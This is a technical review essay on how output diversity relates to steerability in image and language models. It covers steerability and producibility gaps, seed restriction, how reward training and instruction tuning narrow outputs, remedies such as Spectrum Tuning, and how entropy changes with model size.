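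Influence over irrelevant details can also inflate measured capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways a robot could assist a person who has one of four goals. In one, the person can flip seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, which gives 9 bits of capacity over three steps. In the other, the switches are frozen but the person can reach every goal, which gives only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would choose the first option. The same inflation could occur with language models if a prompt precisely controlled the wording of an answer but had little influence on its content.

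The case for concentration has a limit, however, because mutual information can't exceed $H(Y)$, the entropy of the behaviour across instructions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar bound for goals: if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, the outcome can reveal at most one bit about the goal. A model that follows many different instructions must produce many different outputs across them. The argument therefore supports low diversity at a fixed prompt, but not across prompts.

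Even at a fixed prompt, users may want variety in whatever the prompt leaves open. *CoInD* (2025), which concerns image models that combine several attributes, proposes that a model should ideally hold the controlled attributes fixed and let all the others vary. If a user asks for the digit 4 and doesn't mention colour, every image should contain a 4, in varying colours. A model that mostly draws men when a user asks for doctors has concentrated on something the user never specified. If we split the behaviour into a specified part $S$ and an unspecified part $R$, then ideally $H(S\mid U)$ is zero and $H(R\mid U)$ is high. Variation in the unspecified part doesn't reduce $I(U;S)$, so users keep the same control over what they asked for.

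A single entropy figure for the whole output mixes the two parts, so a low figure could mean either good control or needless sameness. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models (models that generate or predict how a scene will develop), reports that diversity and control tend to conflict in practice. Highly diverse models often add irrelevant content when the task is precise, while highly controllable ones do much worse outside the situations in their training data. The survey attributes this to limited capacity, since one model has to represent both how the world can look and which version the user wants. This account is a hypothesis rather than a measured result. The survey acknowledges that almost all claims about diversity in this field are qualitative, and it calls for measures based on conditional entropy and mutual information.

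### What a model can produce and what users can reach

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how well people could steer real models. They start from the producible set $S_m$, which contains all the outputs that a model $m$ can generate, whether or not a user can find the way to them. A user's goal is a reward function $r$ that gives every possible output a value. The output that the user actually ends up with is $h(m,r)$. If $r_X^*$ is the highest reward among all possible outputs and $r_{S_m}^*$ is the highest among those the model can produce, the user's total shortfall splits into two parts:

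$$r_X^*-r(h(m,r))=\underbrace{r_X^*-r_{S_m}^*}_{\text{producibility gap}}+\underbrace{r_{S_m}^*-r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose the best imaginable image is worth 10 points to a user, the best one the model can generate is worth 9, and the one the user gets by prompting is worth 5. The producibility gap is then 1 point and the steerability gap is 4. Extending the model's range could gain the user at most 1 point, while better steering could gain up to 4.

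The steerability gap is hard to measure directly because researchers rarely know what a user wants or what the best output in the producible set would be. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing an output from the model and asking a user to make the same model reproduce it. The reward is the negative of the distance between the user's output and this goal. Since the model has already produced the goal, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining distance is a failure of steering.

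The main study used ten text-to-image models, including versions of DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Participants had five attempts to reproduce each goal image by writing prompts, without seeing the random caption it was made from. The study covered 554 goal images and 277 participants, and other people then rated the results.

The raters judged 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory. They would have been very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. More attempts helped a little. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

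The task is harder than most uses of an image model. Someone who wants an illustration of a vineyard will probably accept many different vineyards, but in this task any detail the prompt left out could count against the result. The 60% figure therefore reflects how hard it is to reach one particular image, not how often users are unhappy with these models in general. All ten models also date from 2024 or earlier.

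Vafa and colleagues also tried to find out whether the users' descriptions or the models were at fault. They asked judges whether each prompt better described the goal image or the image it had produced. The judges chose the goal image for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts, which Vafa and colleagues take as evidence that models often fail to produce what people describe. The 54% is weak support, because judges would also split about evenly if the prompts fitted both images equally well. The 62% is somewhat more convincing, though its standard error is six percentage points.

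### How much of the improvement was luck

Participants could have improved by learning to write better prompts, or by trying several and getting lucky with one. To separate the two, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model, only the participant's first prompt from each of 100 sessions. It wrote more detailed variations without seeing the goal or any of the generated images. The researchers generated an image from each variation and kept the score of the one closest to the goal, as judged by DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two images look to people.

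With as many rewrites as the participants had, this blind procedure achieved 52% of their improvement from first to best attempt, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. It amounts to best-of-N with a perfect verifier, because the program picked the best image using the same measure as the final score. About half of what looked like skilful prompting could therefore have come from drawing more images and keeping the best.

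This weakens the case for concentrated outputs, at least for people who work by trial and error. If a model gave nearly the same image for every rewording of a prompt, blind rewriting would achieve very little, and the participants would have improved little beyond what their skill allowed.

The study found little difference between models of different sizes in the same family, although the larger ones did slightly better. For example, the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 both had an average DreamSim similarity of 0.67. These results show no sign that larger image models are harder to steer with prompts. But Vafa and colleagues didn't measure how diverse each model's outputs were, so the results can't show whether or how concentration affected steering.

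The benchmark may also favour models with less diverse outputs. Each model's goals come from its own outputs, so users have easier targets when a model's images all look alike. If larger models were less diverse, they might score higher on this test without following prompts any better.

A smaller study of five language models gave similar results. Each model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and participants had five attempts to get the model to reproduce this goal headline. They could use words from the original headline but not words that appeared only in the goal, so they couldn't dictate the answer. The study had 62 participants and 118 goal headlines. Raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results, and they judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

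The ban on words makes this test rather artificial, since a user who knows the exact headline they want can normally just type it. The test is more like seeking a style or idea that one can recognise but not describe. Even so, five attempts with feedback should have given participants some chance to learn how the model responded, but on average they seem to have learned very little. *GenCtrl* (2026) likewise finds that controllability isn't guaranteed.

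### Restricting the random seeds

In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues directly changed the variety of an image model's outputs. Image models usually generate their latent noise from a random seed, a number that determines the whole noise vector. They restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds and compared these versions with the default, which has about 4.3 billion.

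In theory, the prompt should determine more of the image when there are fewer seeds. Touchette and Lloyd prove that the control loss can't exceed the entropy of the noise if the control signal, the starting state and the noise together determine the result. With one seed, the entropy of the noise is zero, so the same prompt always gives the same image. The control loss is at most 1 bit with two equally likely seeds and 1.6 bits with three, while the default allows a loss of up to 32 bits.

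The experiment showed the same pattern. As the number of seeds fell, participants got closer to their goal images, but the model could produce fewer images and became worse at matching images from other models. Reducing random variation made the model easier to steer towards the images it could still produce.

However, part of the gain comes from the study's design. In the one-seed version, the goal image and all of the participant's attempts used the same seed, so each attempt began from the same noise as the goal. This could make the images alike even if the participant's prompt was no better. A real user with an image in mind doesn't get this help, because that image may not come from the one seed available to the model.

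The producibility measure is closer to what a user with an outside goal would experience. For each of 50 images from other models, Vafa and colleagues rewrote the original prompt in several ways, combined the rewrites with the permitted seeds, generated up to 30 images and kept the closest match. This is again best-of-N with an accurate verifier, and it worked less well with fewer seeds. Restricting the seeds therefore improved steering by prompt but weakened steering by sampling. Some of the weakening may have come from having fewer draws, since a version with one seed has fewer combinations of prompt and seed to try.

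In another survey, participants could choose the seed as well as the prompt, so they could reuse a seed that gave images in the right style. The survey covered eight of the ten models, because the two versions of DALL-E don't let users set the seed. The average similarity was 0.674 with the choice of seed and 0.672 without it, which is not a significant difference. The seed has a large effect on the image, but nobody can predict that effect from the number. With only five attempts, participants had little opportunity to learn what different seeds did.

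### A model with only one output

A model that can produce only one output is perfectly steerable under the definition of the steerability gap, because the user always gets the best output in the producible set. Such a model would usually be useless, so steerability seems a poor goal.

Vafa and colleagues accept this consequence of the definition, but answer that steerability and producibility have to be measured together, much as statisticians report both false positives and false negatives. Removing choices can close the steerability gap, just as never giving a positive result eliminates false positives. In the earlier example, the user had a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 4, for a total shortfall of 5. If a second model's only output is worth 3 to that user, its steerability gap is 0 but its producibility gap is 7, so the user is worse off.

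The answer works because the two gaps add up to the user's total loss. It also shows that narrowing a model isn't always harmful. If the single output were worth 8, the total loss would be only 2, and this user would be better off with the single-output model. A single output could also serve a group of users who nearly all want the same thing, but it would serve a group with varied goals badly.

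This objection doesn't apply to mutual information, because a model with only one output has $H(Y)=0$ and so has 0 bits of control. Mutual information is therefore better for checking whether the prompt has any effect, while the steerability gap is better for checking whether users get what they asked for.

Vafa and colleagues also deny that models must give up range to become steerable. They point to DALL-E 3, which they describe as more sophisticated than DALL-E 2 and which was no harder to steer. Its average similarity to the goal images was higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.52. This is only one pair of models, and the study does not separately measure how much each can produce. But the result is at least consistent with the aim Bentley (2025) sets for this research in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, which is to make everything a model can produce easy for people to reach.

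### Choosing among variations

Vafa and colleagues tested one way to do this without restricting the model. The user first writes a prompt. The program then changes the latent noise to make two variations of the resulting image, and the user picks one or keeps the current image. This repeats for four rounds, and the user never has to describe what is missing.

If $z$ is the noise behind the current image and $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, the noise for a variation is

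$$z'=\frac{(1-s)z+s\epsilon}{\sqrt{s^2+(1-s)^2}}$$

Here $s$ sets the size of the change, and the denominator keeps the noise's variance the same. At $s=0.1$, the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old, so the image should change little. At $s=0.5$ the correlation is 0.71, and at $s=1$ the program draws a completely new noise vector. The researchers used reinforcement learning to choose $s$ for each round, with a simulated user that always picked the image closest to the goal.

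They then compared the methods in a 500-person study on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model with 860 million parameters. One set of goals came from ordinary captions and the other from descriptions of geometric tile patterns, which are hard to put into words. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim similarity from the first image to the last.

| Method | Ordinary images | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
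| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing variations, with learned step sizes | 0.053 | 0.072 |

With learned step sizes, choosing among variations produced more than twice as much improvement as rewriting prompts in both sets. The exact factor is uncertain because the standard errors for prompt rewriting were 0.010 and 0.015. The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because participants who disliked both variations could keep the current image, while those rewriting prompts had to accept their fifth image even if an earlier one was closer.

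Like any method that steers by changing the noise, this one depends on getting varied images from the same prompt. Vafa and colleagues note that users are more likely to reach their goal if the suggested images clearly differ from one another.

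## The case that post-training, not size, narrows outputs

A third view is that post-training narrows outputs and size has little to do with it. The first two views disagree about how narrower outputs affect steering, but either could hold whether or not size causes the narrowing. Most size comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training, because they use assistants that may also differ in their post-training.

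In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) kept size fixed and changed only the training by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They asked each version to draw from five stated distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, 200 times per distribution. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. After instruction tuning, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The tuned model did better in one of the fifteen comparisons, where Llama matched the 70/30 split almost exactly.

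Jang and colleagues have a good control for the possibility that more training of any kind would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens that weren't instructions, and its average distance was 0.17. They also took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned successor and added varying amounts of it to the base model. For OLMo-2, an open family of models, the distance was 0.24 with none of the difference, 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125% of it.

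Drawing at random on request is an odd task, and none of the base models could do it well for the harder distributions. But the experiment shows that post-training can narrow a model's outputs without changing its size. It can't show how this compares with the effect of size, because the models were all about the same size.

### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues did compare the two effects, using their effective number of choices per token, which they call the branching factor. If a model's outputs are $N$ tokens long and have a total entropy of $H$ in natural units, the branching factor is

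$$B=e^{H/N}$$

We can picture generation as a tree that splits $B$ ways at each of $N$ tokens, giving $B^N$ endpoints. The formula sets $B$ so that $B^N$ equals the effective number of outputs. To estimate $B$, Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt and averaged the model's entropy at each step. For long outputs, they used the average surprise of the tokens actually drawn, which converges to nearly the same value.

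The fall by a factor of two to five is an average over the whole output. At the first few tokens, where the wording often determines what kind of answer follows, the branching factor could drop from about 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly teaches a model to open with stock words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations already present in the base model. To test this, they generated text with the 70-billion-parameter base Llama 3 but used a word from the 8-billion-parameter assistant model whenever the base model had low confidence in its next word. The branching factor fell, and most of the substitutions came early. Part of that fall may result from the test's design, since the assistant's words were substituted exactly where the base model was least confident.

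They then ranked four influences on the branching factor in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families: post-training, size (8 or 13 billion parameters versus 70 billion), model generation and prompt complexity. For each influence, they calculated the difference in average branching factor and expressed it as a share of the total. Post-training had by far the largest share on every task, near or above 80%.

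This is the best single piece of evidence for the third view, but the ranking averages over base models and assistants, so it can't rule out that size has opposite effects before and after post-training. Suppose that going from small to large raises the branching factor from 3 to 4 in base models and lowers it from 2 to 1 in assistants. Small and large models would then both average 2.5, and size would appear to have no effect.

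The ranking may also depend on the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues used temperature 1 for it, but they also report branching factors at temperature 0.6 on science and maths questions. There, post-training lowered the figure from 1.35 to 1.31 for the 8-billion model and from 1.31 to 1.28 for the 70-billion one. Going from the smaller to the larger base model also lowered it from 1.35 to 1.31, so at this setting size mattered about as much as post-training. (The smaller models were Llama 3.1 and the larger ones Llama 3, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

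These small differences compound. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.31 allows about 500 billion effective texts, and 1.35 allows about 20 times as many. The branching factor doesn't distinguish differences in wording from differences in meaning, so it doesn't show how many different answers a verifier would have to choose from.

### How a reward narrows outputs

Why would post-training do this? Much of it consists of training on a reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $\pi_0$ is the base model, $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$ and $b$ the strength of the penalty, the training tries to maximise

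$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ has to equal the same constant. That derivative is $r(y)-b\log[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]-b$, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

A difference in reward is divided by $b$ and then exponentiated. If two outputs are equally likely in the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with $b=0.05$ the better one becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, a split of about 88% to 12%. With $b=0.02$ the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the split is about 99.3% to 0.7%. Ten draws would then include the slightly worse output only about 6.5% of the time.

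*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and takes it as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the base model can produce keeps some probability. But that probability can still be too low for best-of-N to find the output.

The formula needs a difference in reward to work on, and human raters can supply one even between equally good answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that raters tend to favour answers the base model finds more likely, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose this adds $a\log\pi_0(y)$ to the reward. Substituting it into the formula gives

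$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{1+a/b}\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, applied to whole answers instead of tokens. If $a$ equals $b$, all the base probabilities get squared. Two equally good answers with base probabilities of 90% and 10% end up at 98.8% and 1.2%. The raters in this example need no objection to the unusual answer. They only have to like the familiar one a little more.

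### When every correct answer earns the same reward

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check that gives every correct answer the same reward. The formula then predicts no narrowing among correct answers, because equal rewards leave their relative probabilities unchanged from the base model. But some recipes drop the penalty, and Karouzos and colleagues note that the reward training of Olmo 3 had none.

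Without a penalty, nothing in the objective favours one mixture of correct answers over another, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified case in which a model picks one outcome directly and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the current average by $a_i$, then

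$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Two correct answers have the same $a$, but the likelier one has the larger $p$, so its probability grows faster. The increase in $p$ then makes it grow even faster.

Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, whatever the regularisation, seems too strong. A penalty for moving away from the base model changes the objective, so that the optimum keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. The pressure towards collapse also weakens as training succeeds, because once nearly every answer is correct, no correct answer scores much above the average. Suppose two right answers start at 30% and 20% and a wrong one at 50%. By the time the equation brings the wrong answer down to 1%, the right answers are at about 82% and 17%. Variety is lost, but the collapse is far from total. Longer training would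 widen the gap, but more and more slowly.

In practice the narrowing can be severe. For *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built a set of problems with several solutions each, such as colouring a graph, and a program that both checks an answer and identifies which solution it is. They measure variety by the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ:

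$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, this doesn't rise just because the model is right more often. They trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 cases. On the programming problems, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

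In the same test, extra sampling from a finished assistant added little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved a set of graph-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at one problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. In the programming problems, 512 attempts found less than 2% of the known solutions. These results don't show whether the model's size or its training caused the low variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict variety among Qwen2.5 assistants.

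### Spectrum Tuning

Reduced variety at a fixed prompt would matter less if users could still steer the model with a better prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tests this for what it calls in-context steerability, the ability to use new information in the prompt to override what the model would otherwise expect and shift its output distribution accordingly. A model needs this ability to predict how a particular person will answer a survey, given some of that person's earlier answers. The paper distinguishes it from using examples to bring out something the model already knows, such as how to translate.

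The study collected more than 90 tasks that require a model to adapt to something new, drawn from over 40 sources, and compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). It used the best of three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain poor results. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning teaches. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The harm therefore seems specific to tasks that require adaptation.

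Accuracy measures only the model's top answer, and post-training often had a much larger effect on the remaining answers. In a task based on the World Values Survey, the models saw up to 21 of a person's answers and had to predict the next one. Gemma's accuracy barely changed after post-training, from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability of the real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. When the tuned model's top answer is wrong, sampling is now very unlikely to produce the right one. Llama's loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76, so the damage depends heavily on the model or on how its developer trained it.

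Some of this is overconfidence, which a higher temperature might partly correct. It wouldn't restore the lost accuracy, at least where each answer is a single token, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

Spectrum Tuning is a replacement for ordinary instruction tuning. Each training text describes a task and then lists many example outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the examples it has already seen. On new tasks with a fixed set of answers, the retrained models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, but their accuracy was mostly about the same.

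The most useful result for best-of-N comes from 22 tasks where a program could check whether outputs were valid. Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives averages over the three model families.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
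| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When prompted with only a description, the base models gave a verifier fewer valid outputs to choose from than the instruction-tuned models did, because more than 80% of the base models' outputs were invalid. When the prompt included a few examples, the base models gave it about twice as many as the instruction-tuned models. So post-training makes sampling less useful only when users supply examples, and most people just describe what they want.

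The spectrum-tuned models gave more varied outputs than the instruction-tuned ones, but they generally did worse on standard tests of ability and often ignored precise requests such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues tested only one size in each family, so their results support the claim that post-training reduces steerability but don't show whether size does too.

### Which stage removes the variety

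Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, commonly comes next, and reinforcement learning often follows. Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of Olmo 3 through these stages. The table shows changes in the outputs' variety of meaning, as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

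| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by just two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine where the loss of variety occurs. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost variety. Instruct regained about 40% of that loss, so more fine-tuning can restore some variety.

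The last row is only weak evidence that reward training is harmless by itself, which would contradict what d'Aliberti and colleagues found. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models in that row scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, so the training had hardly changed them there. The two studies also use different measures. One compares the meaning of all answers, and the other counts solutions among the correct ones.

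Lost diversity limits steering by reducing how much a model gains from repeated sampling. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and a model trained only by reinforcement learning both scored about 49% with one attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers (majority voting) raised the first model's score by 7% and the second's by 15%. The second model's correct answers were twice as varied. Unlike best-of-N, majority voting needs no verifier, but both depend on the samples differing.

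Yang and colleagues found no fixed pattern across post-training stages either. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on a story task by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

### Retraining for variety

If narrow data reduce output diversity, training on broader data should restore it. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four assistants of two to four billion parameters on people's answers to three large surveys. They divided how often two answers from a model agree by how often two people's answers agree. A ratio of 1 matches the human level, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices. Three of the four models began between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models began below 1, meaning their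 answers were more varied than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning moved models towards 1 whether they started above or below it.

They also prove that this has to happen if the model learns its data well. If $C(p)$ is the chance that two draws from the data match and $C(q)$ is the same for the model, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

If a model is within 0.01 nats of its data, the chance that two of its samples differ is within 0.1 of the same chance for the data. Imitation therefore gives a model roughly the variety of whatever it imitates, and doesn't narrow outputs in general. This helps someone who has varied data for their task, but an assistant has to handle requests for which nobody has collected such data.

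Sorensen and colleagues' method transfers to new tasks, and it doesn't have to start from a base model. When they started from the instruction-tuned weights, the method produced 33.4 distinct valid outputs given only a description, compared with 36.7 from the base weights. At these sizes, ordinary post-training evidently hadn't destroyed the information needed for varied answers.

Reward training needs a different fix, because a solution the model no longer produces can't earn reward. The method of d'Aliberti and colleagues stores one copy of each correct solution found during training and continues training the model on all of them equally. This raised accuracy and variety at three sizes between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, though it can only preserve solutions the model has found at least once. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the current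 batch, so common outcomes lose their advantage. In a small grid world with four equally good goals, ordinary training settled on one, while the corrected version found all four.

A more elaborate approach changes the original training as well. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), a model first learns from documents with short tags for details such as topic, setting and characters. Fine-tuning then uses tagged answers but doesn't train the model to predict the tags, so its choice of tags should stay as varied as it was before. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags and then writes a story to fit them. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one, and average accuracy on standard tests stayed the same. But most of the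 benefit disappeared when the tags were missing from the original training, so the method can't do much for existing models trained without them.

### Whether larger models narrow more

The narrowing could also depend on both size and post-training. A large model's outputs might be more varied than a small model's before post-training and less varied after it.

Springer and colleagues varied both model size and post-training. They asked base and instruction-tuned models to write stories that begin "Once upon a time", using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Another language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other features, and the researchers measured variety as the average entropy of these labels. In both families, variety rose with size among the base models and fell with size among the instruction-tuned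 ones. Asking for several stories at once raised the variety of the tuned models, and for Llama it removed the decline with size, but the tuned models always remained less varied than the base models.

Their explanation is that larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely. In their experiments, models that fit these data better wrote less varied stories, as did models that had seen more examples. This agrees with the bound from Skobelev and colleagues, since a model that closely fits narrow data must produce narrow outputs. Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the model wrote about a wider range of topics when the data covered more of them.

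On this account, post-training determines what the model moves towards and size affects how close it gets, so it may be misleading to ask which of the two is responsible. The base models in this study support the one prediction of the third view that still holds, which is that large models shouldn't be narrow without narrow post-training.

The evidence that larger models narrow more under the same recipe is weaker. For the public models, Springer and colleagues relied on the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, and nothing guarantees that a developer treats a 1-billion and a 70-billion model alike. They did use one recipe for the three sizes they trained themselves, with these results on the story task:

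| Parameters | Base | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss | With tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 | 8.30 |

The loss is greatest in the middle-sized model and least in the smallest, and the fine-tuned models end up about equally varied at all three sizes. In the OLMo-2 results from Yang and colleagues, the larger model lost less. The 13-billion-parameter model lost 37% to 41% of its branching factor and the seven-billion-parameter model lost 54% to 63%, depending on whether the losses from the two stages are added or compounded. But this comparison covers only two sizes and uses a different measure, and the two models may not have had identical post-training.

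If larger models are less varied because they fit narrow data more closely, variety should stop falling with size once fine-tuning no longer teaches the model which topics to choose. Springer and colleagues found this on two sets of chat prompts, where variety rose with size in the models trained with tags.

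## Whether diversity falls with size in language models

Most of the evidence that diversity rises with size in base models and falls with size in instruction-tuned ones comes from one story-writing task. Other researchers have measured diversity in other ways, from the entropy of single tokens to the rhymes in a million poems, and their results don't all agree.

### Base models

Base models allow the simplest comparison across sizes because they have had no post-training. Pythia, an open family of base models, is especially useful because all its sizes were trained on the same text. In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran Pythia models of different sizes over Wikipedia passages and recorded the entropy of the next-token prediction at each position. On average, larger models had lower entropy.

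Their explanation is that larger models rule out more wrong options. When the next words in a passage are the name of a film's screenwriter, a small model that hasn't learned the name spreads its probability over many plausible ones. A larger model is more likely to have learned it, so its entropy is lower. When the next word starts a new sentence, many words are acceptable, and small and large models have similar entropy. On this account, entropy falls with size towards a limit that depends on the passage. The limit is low for the screenwriter's name and high for the new sentence.

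Chang, Peng and colleagues used this idea to build a sampler. They trained a small network to predict how entropy changes with size at each position and what it would be in an infinitely large model. If the model in use has $d$ nats more entropy than that limit, the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is an adjustable setting. At $T=1$, it keeps the top 90% of the probability when the excess is 0.1 nats and the top 37% when it is 1 nat. With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the sampler produced more factual and more varied text than nucleus sampling, which keeps the same share of probability at every position.

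That result gives the explanation some support, because it suggests that much of the entropy that larger models lose was error. It isn't a full test, since the fitted curves are constrained to fall or stay level, while Chang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model sometimes has higher entropy at a given position. If the explanation is right, this fall in entropy helps best-of-N, because probability moves from the wrong names to the right one, which increases coverage of the right answer.

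Increasing a base model's size evidently doesn't, by itself, make its output as varied as its training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares generated continuations with real training text by estimating the effective number of different texts in each, counting similar texts as partly the same. The main experiments used models with about one billion parameters, but the diversity gap persisted in larger ones. For OLMo 3 with seven billion parameters, the generated text was 12% less diverse than the training text when the sampler drew from the unmodified distribution, 16% less with nucleus sampling and 33% less when it always took the most likely token. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had substantial gaps.

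### Entropy compared with human text

If entropy falls with size, it could fall too far. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* tests for this with a calibration error, which Cao, Valiant and Liang define as

$$H(\hat p)-\mathcal{L}(p^*\,\|\,\hat p)$$

where $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy of the model's own text and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average surprisal on human text, both per token. A positive error means too much entropy and a negative error means too little.

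Cao, Valiant and Liang tested base models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 examples from each of three sources: Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. The models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer. The researchers suspect that a model occasionally samples a token that was very rare in its training data and then has to continue from an unfamiliar context, which makes more unusual tokens likely.

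Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on ordinary text. The calibration error on Wikipedia passages and stories was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger would have about 21% less error. For programs the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would reduce the error by about 75%. On text, the error fell somewhat faster with size in newer model families (exponents around −0.13) than in older ones (close to zero).

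A simple model of rare tokens predicts this difference between text and programs. Suppose the frequency of the $r$-th most common token is proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. After training on $m$ tokens, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once in training is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. The value of $\alpha$ was 1.5 for the programs and about 1.11 for the stories, which predicts exponents of −0.33 and −0.10. The researchers acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the rule, but it fits them quite well.

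A nearly constant calibration error is consistent with Pythia's falling entropy. Larger models also predict human text better, so both terms in the calibration error can fall while their difference stays about the same. By this standard, even the largest base models in the test had too much entropy.

Instruction tuning changes this by lowering the models' entropy and raising their surprisal on human text, so they gave less probability to what people wrote. In Qwen2.5, both effects were stronger in larger models, and the largest had too little entropy. But Cao and colleagues did not find the same pattern reliably in other model families, and they call for experiments with more controlled instruction tuning.

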